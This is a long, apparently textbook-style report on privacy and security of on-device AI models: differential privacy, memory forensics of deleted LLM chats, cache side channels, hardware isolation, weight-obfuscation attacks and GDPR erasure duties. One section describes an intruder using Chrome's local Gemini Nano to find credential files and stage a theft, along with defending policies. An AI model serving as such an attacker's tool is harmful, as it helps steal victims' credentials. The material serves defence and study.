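Pruning can reveal private data through the choice of which weights to remove. In *Differentially Private Model Compression*, Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues (2022) reset the remaining weights to their original public values after each pruning round. The pruned model still depended on the private data, because that data had determined which weights were kept. They therefore used DP-SGD throughout.

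Distillation has a similar problem. Training the student with DP-SGD doesn't protect the patients if the teacher was trained without it, because the teacher's outputs depend on all of its training records. Both models need private training, and they have to share the privacy budget.

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested these methods on BERT, keeping ε below 4.25 for every model. The full model averaged 85.2% on four language tasks. A version with half the layers scored 80.3% after private distillation, hardly better than the 80.0% it reached with private fine-tuning alone. DistilBERT, a model of the same size already distilled on public text, scored 81.9%. The best compressed model was a version of BERT with half its weights set to zero, which scored 83.5%.

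These results favour compressing the model before training it on private data. The skin cancer company could take a small public image model, fine-tune it once on the patients' photographs with DP-SGD, and round the result to 8 and 4 bits without using the photographs again. It would then use its whole privacy budget to train the model to recognise melanomas.

Another approach keeps the private records away from the student. In *Private Model Compression via Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2018) trained a student for phones on public pictures only. The teacher had learned from sensitive data, so they clipped its training signal, added noise, and limited the number of queries. On pictures of house numbers, the student was 20 times smaller and lost 0.97% accuracy, with an ε of 9.83. But the method as described adds the noise to the loss, and adding a random constant to a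 loss does not normally change the gradient the student learns from. A company should therefore have the proof and the code checked before relying on that ε.

### How well the defences work in tests

Li and colleagues tested CompLeak on an image classifier and a version with 70% of its weights pruned, with and without DP-SGD:

| Noise multiplier | ε | Attack accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
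|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 86.5% | 40.4% |
| 0.2 | 707.15 | 73.4% | 13.2% |
| 0.5 | 32.92 | 71.6% | 10.2% |

The defence clearly weakened this attack but gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. With an ε of 32.92, some outcome could be 200 trillion times as likely with a patient's data as without it, so a better attack might recover much of what this one missed. This attack still found members about 100 times as often as it wrongly flagged outsiders. Li and colleagues kept the noise low because more would have reduced the classifier's accuracy.

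The noise multiplier alone doesn't determine how private a model is. VaultGemma's was 0.61, only slightly higher than the 0.5 in this test, yet its ε is 2. Its training data contained roughly 13 billion sequences, so each had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch. A hospital dataset is far smaller, which makes the same guarantee much harder to achieve.

Fu and colleagues compared differential privacy with two defences that have no guarantee. Dropout switches off a random share of the model's units at each training step, which makes it harder to memorise examples. Adversarial regularisation penalises the model during training when a simulated attacker can recognise its training records. The table shows the accuracy of two attacks on their CIFAR-100 classifier, before and after 4-bit quantisation with a method called HAWQ:

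| Defence | Black-box, original | Black-box, 4-bit | White-box, original | White-box, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 84.2% | 87.7% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 53.3% | 51.3% | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Dropout, 15% | 55.6% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Dropout, 20% | 51.2% | 50.4% | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 51.2% | 50.1% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 50.3% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

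Differential privacy protected against the attacks most consistently but reduced the model's accuracy the most. Fu and colleagues prefer 15% dropout, which kept accuracy highest and left the attacks only slightly more successful.

The preference for dropout over differential privacy rests on a doubtful measure, the model's accuracy on its training pictures. A model that memorises less will do worse on those pictures, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much accuracy differential privacy would lose on new patients. The attack results are also only average accuracies. Dropout is easy to add and worth using, but the company has to test the resulting model as if it had no defence.

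### Differential privacy in real products

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, shows that strong privacy guarantees are practical for a small model with millions of contributors. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new training system in which phones upload encrypted typing data to sealed server hardware. Only published programs can process the data, so outsiders can check the privacy claim. Because the system collects the data before training starts, it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. For one English model, this reduced the noise multiplier needed for the same guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16.

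Google reports Gboard's budget as ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. The English model in production had a ρ of 0.641, and the best new one has 0.215. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. Companies commonly convert ρ to ε, as *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) notes. A standard formula is:

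ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With a δ of one in 10 billion, the production model's ε is about 8.3 and the new model's is about 4.7. The conversion makes both look weaker than they are. Gboard's method relies on bell-curve noise, for which the exact limit on membership inference is:

true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + √(2ρ))

An attack with a 0.1% false positive rate could identify at most about 2.5% of the contributing devices from the production model, or 0.75% from the new one. Models with the same ε can offer quite different protection, so a reviewer should ask for the full privacy accounting.

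Microsoft used a looser privacy budget for SwiftKey, with an ε of 14 and a δ of one in 100 million. Abouelenin and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on users' typing and quantised it to about 6 MB. With 1.9 million users, private training lowered the share of next words the model predicted correctly from 17.05% to 16.31%. With 6.8 million users and more public text, the loss was 0.1 percentage points. Some users contributed 20 sentences and others 67,000. The team sampled all sentences equally but allowed each user only once per batch, so heavy typists took part more often, and a guarantee that covers every user has to be based on the heaviest typist.

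Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model small enough for a phone, with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is at most 2 per sequence, with a δ of about one in 9 billion. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages and found none that it could complete from memory. They warn that private fine-tuning alone leaves the pre-training data exposed, so a company that calls a model private should specify which data is protected.

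This protection made VaultGemma perform much worse. It answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without this protection, though some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods. Overall, VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Private training can also make a language model produce more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles about topics absent from its earlier training data, then had it write about them. Without private training, 37.7% of its claims about AI topics were correct. This fell to 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8, slightly below the 32.9% measured before fine-tuning. The private models often scored better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so a company that checked only perplexity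 would have missed the problem. Looking up medical facts in a reviewed database is safer than relying on a privately trained model to recall them.

### Choosing a budget, and what to do without one

Experts disagree about how high ε can be. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, reports general agreement that values below 1 are strong. It calls about 10 a "sweet spot" for keeping complex models useful, but says that some experts dispute guarantees this loose, and it recommends testing such models with attacks. That seems right for the skin cancer app, because an ε of 10 could in theory allow almost any attack to succeed. Attacks can also expose mistakes in the software. For example, an attack that reliably finds 2% of members at 0.1% false positives disproves a claim that the model's ε is 1. NIST has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais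 and colleagues, 2025) for checking a supplier's claim.

If every useful privacy budget makes the app miss too many melanomas, the company can still reduce the leakage in other ways. The easiest is to quantise without retraining, as it did for version A. Li and colleagues recommend this because it adds the least leakage of the methods they studied.

They also suggest fine-tuning a compressed model on separate data from similar people. This avoids reinforcing what the model remembers about the original patients, but the people in the new data then become members of the training set. Licensed photographs from people who agreed to their publication would therefore be a good choice.

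Fine-tuning on a small, fixed part of the original data is a poor substitute for fine-tuning on separate data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned model on 10% of its training pictures, their attack was right 64.2% of the time for those pictures and 61.0% for the rest. When they used 90% of the pictures, the figures were 61.8% and 61.4%. If version C needs fine-tuning and the company has no separate data, the company should not use its rarest and most valuable cases.

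## Protecting the model and the user's data while the model runs

Private training protects the patients in the training data, but not the user whose photograph the model is processing. The phone has to hold that photograph in readable form while the model runs. Phone makers and researchers are trying to isolate this processing in hardware, which can also hide the model's weights.

### What a running model keeps in memory

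While the skin cancer classifier runs, the phone's memory holds the photograph, the intermediate values from each layer and the result. A language model keeps more, because it has to keep track of a conversation. Suppose the company adds a chat assistant that answers questions about moles. Its memory would contain:

- **Tokens.** The app stores prompts and answers as whole numbers, which anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into text. They include text that the user never typed, such as instructions or messages that the app adds to the prompt.
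- **The KV cache.** These are intermediate values for the earlier tokens, which the model keeps so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. A small Llama 3.2 model stores about 16,400 numbers per token, so 256 tokens take up almost 9 MB.
- **A personal adapter**, if the app fine-tunes the model on the user's own messages. Anyone who copies the adapter can attack it with membership inference, and every record they find belongs to the same person.

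Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily remove these values. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues present ORISA, a forensic tool from Georgia Tech. In one test, they used ChatterUI, an Android app that runs openly downloadable models, to give a model 100 invented facts about a project. The model could process only 256 tokens at a time, so by the end it had access to only 14 of the facts. The researchers then deleted the conversation, copied the app's memory and loaded what remained into a new session, where the model recalled 26 facts.

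The new session could recall more than the original because the app had not yet overwritten some older values. The original session no longer used them, but ORISA made them usable again by giving the new session a longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once).

The full experiment covered ten apps, three models and two very short window lengths, 256 and 512 tokens. After deletion, ORISA recovered every token and cached value inside the window. It also recovered an average of 38% of the older tokens and 33% of the older cached values (the abstract gives slightly different figures). A longer window would hold more of the conversation, so ORISA would recover more of it completely.

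The attack requires a lot of access. In the test, the app was still running and the researchers had full control of the phone, a rooted Pixel 6. Xu and colleagues note that police often use commercial tools and undisclosed flaws to copy a phone's memory. In *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted*, Keverenge (2026) adds that the work doesn't show that anyone can recover chats with cloud services this way. In the threat model, ORISA matters most when the attacker is malware with full system rights or someone who seizes a phone and can get into it.

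Xu and colleagues go too far when they argue that investigators can treat the rebuilt session's answers as credible evidence because the session responds as the original would have. They asked 150 questions about facts that nobody had given the model, and both the original and rebuilt sessions invented answers to 26 of them. A suspect could therefore face evidence that a model made up. The recovered tokens are much better evidence, because they record the actual conversation.

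An app can reduce the risk by overwriting the tokens and the cache when the user deletes a conversation, then closing the process that runs the model. This may not remove every copy, because Android moves the cache to a compressed area called zRAM when memory runs short, according to *mzCache* (2026), a study of how phones manage memory for language models. The company can check for remaining copies by typing an unusual phrase into its assistant, deleting the conversation and searching a copy of the test phone's memory for the phrase's tokens.

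Values can also remain in files. Samsung's Gallery app groups photographs by person using face vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from each face. Park, Park and Kim showed that some of these vectors remain after the user permanently deletes a person. With reference photographs, their tool detected deleted people 95.67% of the time, about as often as it detected people still in the app (95.62%). If the skin cancer app stores similar vectors to match a mole with last year's picture, it should delete them along with the picture.

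### When an intruder uses the model

A general-purpose model can also help someone who has already broken into a computer. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) studied an attacker who controls an ordinary user account and uses Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano to sort through the victim's files. The model flagged 93% of the files that contained passwords or other credentials. About 90% of its flags were correct when the other files were ordinary code, but only 65% when they contained realistic decoys.

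The model was poor at planning. It completed a simulated theft in 60% of attempts when given only a general goal, and in 82% (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan and a checklist.

The attacker could have read the same files without the model, but the model makes the attack faster and harder to notice. It sends nothing over the network, and the provider has no account to close. Chrome doesn't treat access to the model as a security boundary, on the grounds that a program running as the user can already do whatever the user can. Google therefore closed the researchers' report without a fix. That position is consistent, but it leaves whoever manages the computer to defend against the attack.

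Fleshman and Lucas tested four Chrome policies that an organisation can set. Two of them fully block the model:

- Setting *BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled* to false makes the model unavailable to web pages.
- Setting *GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings* to 1 deletes the model and prevents Chrome from downloading it again.

Two of the four settings disable legitimate features. The other two restrict Chrome's debugging tools and block only one of the routes to the model. None is on by default. Organisations that keep the model can watch for scripts that start Chrome with an unusual profile, but the researchers have not tested this warning sign on real company logs.

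The skin-lesion classifier would be useless to such an intruder because it can only classify lesions. The risk comes with general assistants, so a company that needs only one narrow function has a security reason to ship a narrow model.

### Leaks through shared hardware

A program can get information about another program on the same machine without reading that program's memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs share. One program can detect which parts of memory another has been using by timing its own memory accesses.

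Language models are unusually exposed to this because they look up each token in a large table with one row per token, so anyone who knows which row the model read also knows the token. *I Know What You Said* (2025) used this leak to infer both the user's input and the model's output. The attack can work even if a graphics chip does most of the calculation. It misses some tokens and gets others wrong, and it scrambles the order of the input tokens because the model processes them together.

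*Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack on the step that turns the model's output back into text. Every language model needs this step, so the attack requires fewer assumptions about the victim's software. It also has to cope with noise, and it groups tokens that look alike in the cache.

Both attacks need a program, such as a malicious app, running on the victim's machine. For language models, the attacks weaken the threat model's assumption that such an app can read only what the user allows. But a company would have to test how well the attacks work on the phones it supports.

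Several apps on a device use the same graphics chip. If neither the chip nor its software clears the memory between apps, one app may be able to read fragments of another's calculations. A company can ask the chip maker whether the memory is cleared, and have its own app overwrite sensitive values after each use.

### How hardware isolation works

Hardware isolation lets a phone run a model where the main operating system cannot read it. Phones have two main ways to do this.

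The older one is a trusted execution environment, such as Arm's TrustZone. It divides the phone into a normal world, which contains Android and ordinary apps, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The processor runs in one world at a time, and a small program called a monitor switches it between them. While it is in the normal world, a hardware controller blocks every attempt to read secure memory, even by the core of Android. Other controllers block access to devices such as the AI chip in the same way.

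The newer one is a protected virtual machine, which relies on a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system. An operating system normally uses a table to control which memory each program can use. The hypervisor adds a second table that the operating system cannot change. If the hypervisor removes a piece of memory from that second table, the operating system can no longer reach it, even by changing its own table.

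Both methods require trusting the chip, the monitor or hypervisor, and the software that runs the model inside, but this is far less code to trust than a full operating system. According to Wu and colleagues, the Linux kernel, which Android uses, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities. In TZ-LLM, Wang and colleagues keep the trusted code small by putting only the essential part of their AI chip's control software in the secure world, about 1,000 lines instead of the usual 60,000 or so.

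Independent testing is another reason to trust Android's hypervisor, pKVM. It passed a security evaluation by the testing laboratory Dekra, according to Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level*. Its SESIP Level 5 certificate covers resistance to skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. But the certificate applies only to the hypervisor, so a flaw in the AI software inside the virtual machine could still expose the user's data.

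### Three designs compared

TrustZone was built for small tasks such as managing keys, and a language model is far too large for its usual setup. TrustZone can protect only a few regions of memory, each a single continuous block. Wu and colleagues needed 6.44 seconds to assemble an 8 GB block on a board that was already using half its memory, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory. The AI chip is also normally outside TrustZone's protection, so the model has to run on the slower main processor. Wang and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion weights running this way took 164 seconds just to read a 512-token prompt.

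TZ-LLM and FlexServe, both from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, solve these problems in different ways. Google's AISeal is a commercial system with a different purpose:

| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe | AISeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Keep the weights secret | Keep the weights and the user's data secret | Keep the user's personal data secret |
| Threats covered | Takeover of the operating system, and devices that read memory directly | The same | Takeover of the operating system |
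| Threats excluded | Physical attacks, side channels, attacks that only stop the model | The same, plus theft of an ordinary app's inputs and outputs | Not given |
| Speed | First token 5% to 28% later and the rest 1% to 5% slower than without protection | First token 2.4 times sooner than with an improved TrustZone design | Not given |
| Devices | A development board running OpenHarmony | A development board | Android 17 phones with pKVM |

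TZ-LLM hides much of the delay by loading the weights in the order the model uses them. The first layers can run while the secure world is still assembling memory and decrypting the later ones. The AI chip switches between the two worlds as needed.

FlexServe doesn't need a continuous block of memory because its hypervisor can hide ordinary pieces wherever they are and return them when other apps need the space. Wang and colleagues had rejected this approach for TZ-LLM because, in their tests, the hypervisor's second memory table slowed other apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, and it didn't stop devices from reading memory directly. FlexServe addresses both problems by using the table only while a protected model is active and adding separate controls on devices' memory access. Other apps ran at 97.2% of their normal speed alongside the model, which seems acceptable.

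FlexServe beat the improved TrustZone design, which resembles TZ-LLM in using overlapped loading and a secure AI chip. This suggests that FlexServe is faster than TZ-LLM, but Wu and colleagues built the comparison system themselves. Neither FlexServe nor TZ-LLM has been shown to work on a phone people can buy.

FlexServe's extra exclusion matters most for the skin cancer app. The user takes a photograph with an ordinary app, and the main operating system passes the photograph to the model. An attacker who has taken over that system can copy the photograph before it reaches the secure world and read the diagnosis when it comes out. FlexServe would still protect the weights and cached values inside the secure world, so a copy of the app's memory would not include the KV cache that ORISA relies on. To protect the photograph and the diagnosis, the company would need a secure path from the camera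 to the model and from the model to the screen.

Because TZ-LLM and FlexServe exclude side channels, a company that adopts either should test for the cache leaks described above.

AISeal starts with protecting the user's data. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a protected virtual machine that holds an encrypted database of personal context from sources such as emails, messages and calendars. An assistant inside it can search the database and summarise the user's day, and only the final answer should leave. This could greatly reduce what malware can steal, because the raw messages stay inside. A reviewer should ask whether malware that controls the rest of the phone could pose as the user and request one summary after another.

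Ang and Jiang describe running models in this vault as a future integration, so Google's announcement doesn't mean that Gemini Nano already runs there. The skin cancer company would also have to find out whether it could put its own model inside.

AISeal arrives with Android 17, according to Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). Many phones will probably lack it for years. Google's requirements for Gemini Intelligence, a related set of AI features, include pKVM, at least 12 GB of memory and a flagship chip, according to Droid Life's *Gemini Intelligence on your Pixel or Galaxy phone looking doubtful* (2026). AISeal's requirements may be lower, but the oldest phones, which receive version C of the skin cancer model, are unlikely to meet them.

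### Why designers hide only part of a model

Many designs isolate only part of a model, because running all of it inside a trusted execution environment can be very slow. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) measured the difference on a desktop computer, using a version of Llama 2 cut down to four layers. The model produced 17.4 tokens per second on the graphics chip, 1.8 when fully isolated and 8.4 when partly isolated. The isolated runs may have been simulations, because the study used Intel's SGX isolation, which Intel does not offer on the processor listed in the paper.

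Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying an input X by a matrix of weights W. In a partly isolated design, the trusted part disguises W and hands it to the fast but untrusted graphics chip. The chip does the multiplication, and the trusted part removes the disguise from the result. The simplest disguise adds a matrix of random numbers, R:

X × (W + R) − X × R = X × W

This hides W well, but calculating X × R takes as much work as X × W, so the trusted part might as well do the original multiplication itself. Designers therefore use disguises that take less computation to remove. They change the order of the columns in W, multiply each column by a secret factor, alter a few entries, or add a matrix with a simple structure.

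The disguises that take little computation leave patterns that an attacker can recognise with the help of a public model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model, which changes one column of weights from (3, 4) to (3.1, 4.0). The trusted part then doubles the column to (6.2, 8.0) and moves it to another position. The attacker can compare the disguised column with every column of the public model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point in the same direction and 0 for columns at right angles. The similarity is 0.9999 for the original column and only 0.02 for an unrelated one such as (4, −3). The match reveals the column's original position, and the ratio of the two columns' lengths, about 2.02, is close to the secret factor of 2. Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, so accidental matches are much less likely than in this example.

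Researchers have been breaking and repairing such designs for several years. By 2024, they had shown that attackers could use public models to defeat several kinds of disguise. Wang and colleagues describe one response, TEESlice, which trains the model so that the weights outside the trusted part don't depend on private data. In 2025, an attack called ArrowMatch defeated designs that reordered and rescaled columns. The study that introduced the attack also proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak.

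Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak about a year after it appeared. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* shows that the weight disguises in several leading designs, including ArrowCloak, combine the same four operations, which take little compute. It also presents an attack, Collapse, that works against any combination of the four. Many designs change the disguise every few rounds to stop attackers from collecting information about it, but each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights, and Collapse combines these views. It then improves its copy of the model using the original model's answers to a small set of examples, typically less than 1% of the size of the original training set.

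Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and obtained accurate copies despite earlier defences. They also propose two new disguises. With these added, the copies were on average no better than those an attacker could make from the model's answers alone. They do not call this secure in general, because they did not adapt Collapse to the new disguises. Since earlier defences have been broken, a company should expect someone to try adapting it.

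Accuracy also doesn't fully measure the risk to patients. Their data account only for the small difference between the public model and the fine-tuned one. An attacker might copy the model's diagnostic skill without recovering the details that identify a patient, or the reverse. A company relying on a partly isolated model should therefore run membership inference on the best copy an attacker can recover.

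If a company hides only part of a model, it makes sense to isolate everything trained on patient data and leave the public weights outside. An adapter suits this because it is small and separate, and SecureInfer keeps its adapters in the isolated part. But an attacker who can see the exact numbers entering and leaving a simple adapter can still solve for the combined effect of its weights, given enough examples. TEESlice and SecureInfer therefore also mask the values that enter and leave the isolated part.

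### What a hidden model still reveals

Even if nobody reads the weights, the phone's owner can still run the model on any photograph and see the output. Black-box attacks such as LiRA and RMIA need only confidence scores from the model, and one output per photograph can be enough. Perfect isolation therefore wouldn't stop an insurer from testing whether a claimant's photograph was in the training data if the app returns confidence scores.

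An attacker can also use the model's answers to train an imitation of it. SecureInfer tested this with 1,000 queries and reports that its defences limited the imitation to matching 56.4% of the original's tokens. Those defences included random changes to the outputs, which probably account for the improvement, because isolation cannot hinder an attack that uses only the outputs.

Hiding the weights rules out attacks that need them, but how much this helps depends on the model. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, hiding them would have protected many members of the CIFAR-100 training set but almost none of the Location records. It also prevents an attacker from reconstructing photographs directly from the weights, or from rounding the weights again to recover data the company had made the model forget.

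An isolated program can also enforce rules that an attacker could remove from an ordinary app. It can calculate the probabilities inside and release only the label "benign" or "melanoma". It can also limit how many photographs it will classify each day. At 20 a day, testing a million photographs would take 137 years on one phone, although an attacker with 1,000 phones would need 50 days. As on a server, the two rules work best together. The count must persist after the app is reinstalled or the phone is reset, or the attacker can start again.

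These benefits last only until someone breaks the isolation on one phone and copies the weights. They also depend on the company isolating every version. If it isolates version A on new flagship phones but ships versions B and C as ordinary files, it should test all three as if their weights were public, because all three were trained on the same photographs.

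## Updating, withdrawing and erasing after release

After release, a company can replace a model, tell its app to stop opening it, and stop issuing the keys that unlock it. These measures work on phones that still connect to the company's servers, but not on copies that people have already taken. This makes a patient's request for erasure hard to honour. An update that removes the patient's data can also help an attacker who kept the old file.

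### How far an update reaches

Revoking a key stops new phones from unlocking the model, but a phone that stored the key for offline use still has it. The company could have the app stop running the model after 30 days without contacting the server, but this would also disable the feature for people who stay offline that long.

A device that runs an old model may not have enough free space to download its replacement. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space to download models that take up about 4 GB. If the old model leaks, the app should therefore delete it immediately and not wait for the replacement.

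Google's 14.5% estimate for Play Integrity's strong verdict, described earlier, gives a rough idea of how many phones lack a security update from the past year. If the same share applied to the skin cancer app's 10 million phones, about 1.45 million would lack one. Many of these could still receive a new model, because app stores update apps separately from the operating system, but they are also the easiest phones to copy the new model from. The company should therefore track both the share of phones that have deleted the old model and the share with recent security updates.

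### How erasure can expose the person erased

The most thorough way to erase someone's data from a model is to retrain it without their records. The new file contains nothing learned from those records, but an attacker with both the old and new files can look for what changed. Unlearning methods that need less computation than retraining share this weakness, and quantising the model afterwards can restore the data they were meant to remove.

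Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this on language models. They fine-tuned each model on a full dataset, then fine-tuned a fresh copy without the records to be erased. Their attack writes text one token at a time, favouring tokens that the old model considers more likely than the new one does:

log score = log p(new) + w × (log p(old) − log p(new))

With w = 2, the score is p(old)² / p(new). Suppose that, after a patient's name and symptoms, the old model gives "eczema" a probability of 50% and "melanoma" 40%, while the new one gives them 60% and 10%. Eczema scores 0.25 / 0.6, or about 0.4, and melanoma scores 0.16 / 0.1, or 1.6. The comparison therefore points to melanoma, although eczema was more likely under the old model alone. The attack also ignores tokens with an extremely low probability under the old model, which keeps the text coherent.

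The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest of an erased record exactly, given its beginning or a few details about the patient:

| Model and data | New model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, news articles | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, news articles | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The comparison added less when the old model had trained for longer, because that model had already memorised more of the text.

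An erasure update can still be worthwhile. In the medical test, it reduced extraction from 14% to zero for attackers who had only the new file, but raised it to 21% for those who had also kept the old one. On these figures, the update lowers the average extraction rate as long as fewer than two thirds of attackers have the old file, since 0.21 × 2/3 = 0.14. However, the person who asked for erasure may care more about one determined attacker than about the average.

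Simple models can reveal even more. In ordinary linear regression, the change in the weights points straight to the deleted record:

deleted record's features ∝ C × (old weights − new weights)

C is a table of how the features vary together, and an attacker can estimate it from similar people's data. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstructions for linear regression and good ones for linear models trained on features extracted by another model. A company that trains only the last layer of a public image model has a similar model, so it should test for this attack.

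Erasure can also affect the privacy of patients who stay in the dataset. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) retrained image classifiers without some of their training pictures. The share of remaining pictures that an older attack flagged as training data rose from 80.3% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10, and by 7 to 11 percentage points on three other datasets. These figures leave out false positives, so the attack may have flagged more pictures of every kind. Their own attack, which compares the models from before and after erasure, is more worrying. In one test, it correctly identified whether a picture had been erased, kept or never included 95.6% of the time, so it could reveal that a patient had asked for erasure.

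Once the old model is on phones, defences are weak. Wu, Pang and colleagues retrained with up to ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed, which barely hindered their attack. Adding heavy noise during retraining reduced extraction to roughly the level possible from the old model alone, but ruined the new model. No update can remove what the old file reveals, so the protection has to be in the first release. If the company trains both versions with differential privacy, the combined privacy budget limits what anyone can learn by comparing them.

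### When the weights count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, including erasure in certain cases. It does not apply to anonymous information, so the company first has to determine whether its weights are anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if, for every person in that data, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else, including their cost, the time they take and the other information available.

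The EDPB says a public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use, because unknown people can attack it in unknown ways. A model on 10 million phones is much closer to a public one, even if the company never meant to publish it. For the skin cancer app, this has several consequences:

- White-box attacks and comparisons with other released versions count as reasonably likely means, so the company has to test for both.
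- Output filters and query limits count for little.
- If the model exposes even one patient, it isn't anonymous.
- Passing a test is evidence only of resistance to that attack, so the company has to repeat its analysis as attacks improve.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, has since turned the opinion into practical guidance. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists warning signs such as rare cases, duplicates, overfitting and fine-tuning on personal data. In one of its examples, a model predicts lung cancer from patients' histories and locations, and the small number of patients from a few areas is enough to require attack tests. CNIL also accepts that a system built around a non-anonymous model can fall outside the GDPR, but only if even a malicious user cannot recover the model by reasonably likely means. An ordinary model file in an app would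 fail that condition, but a fully isolated model might meet it, at least until someone breaks the isolation.

Regulators have disagreed about whether model weights can be personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models store no personal data. In its view, the weights record relationships between fragments of words, not information about identifiable people, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board noted that national authorities had no common position and said that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection.

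Hamburg's argument is somewhat convincing for a typical web page in a huge training set, which may leave no detectable trace. It is much weaker for a model that was fine-tuned on a clinic's letters and can complete a patient's telephone number. The EDPB's case-by-case approach seems better because it depends on what an attacker can obtain.

No change to the GDPR has settled the matter. In 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced this agreement, which is only the member states' position for negotiations with the European Parliament.

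### What an erasure request requires

Deleting a patient's photographs from the training set is fairly simple, but an erasure request can also cover the model's weights if they are not anonymous. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) calls retraining the most effective response and lets companies handle several requests in one round. The company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the number or complexity of requests justifies it. The skin cancer company retrains every three months, so a request that arrives just after a release and waits for the next one would take the full three months allowed.

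CNIL suggests filtering a model's outputs when retraining would be disproportionate, provided that nobody can bypass the filter. A filter on a copied model doesn't meet that condition, because whoever holds the copy can bypass it. A filter that lists the people who asked for erasure would be worse, because the app would put that list on every phone.

Lawyers and regulators differ on whether a patient can insist on full retraining. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites legal scholars who say yes, because no other method has a proven guarantee. CNIL weighs the cost of retraining against the sensitivity of the data. It says a company may in principle refuse when a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that is very expensive to retrain, but should in principle offer a solution when a model for insurers reveals a claimant's settlement. The skin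 cancer patients' case is closer to the claimant's, and their classifier is cheap to retrain.

A company may also reply that it cannot identify the patient in the model. CNIL accepts this in many cases, but says people should be able to supply more information, such as a photograph. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that companies could use this reply as a loophole.

Under the GDPR, the company must then tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform other organisations that are using the data. CNIL adds that companies should supply the new version of the model and encourage recipients to delete older ones. Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a public model, noting that Llama has had more than a billion downloads.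 Others may also have built new models from the original, and replacing it doesn't change those. The company can at least remake its own adapters, compressed versions and distilled students.

### Rules on security and installation

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including fixing vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

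The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. Copying a model from one's own phone doesn't seem to meet that definition, although the company would still have to check whether it counts as a severe incident. The skin cancer app is probably exempt, because the Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules, which have their own reporting duties. An app that sorts holiday photos would normally be covered.

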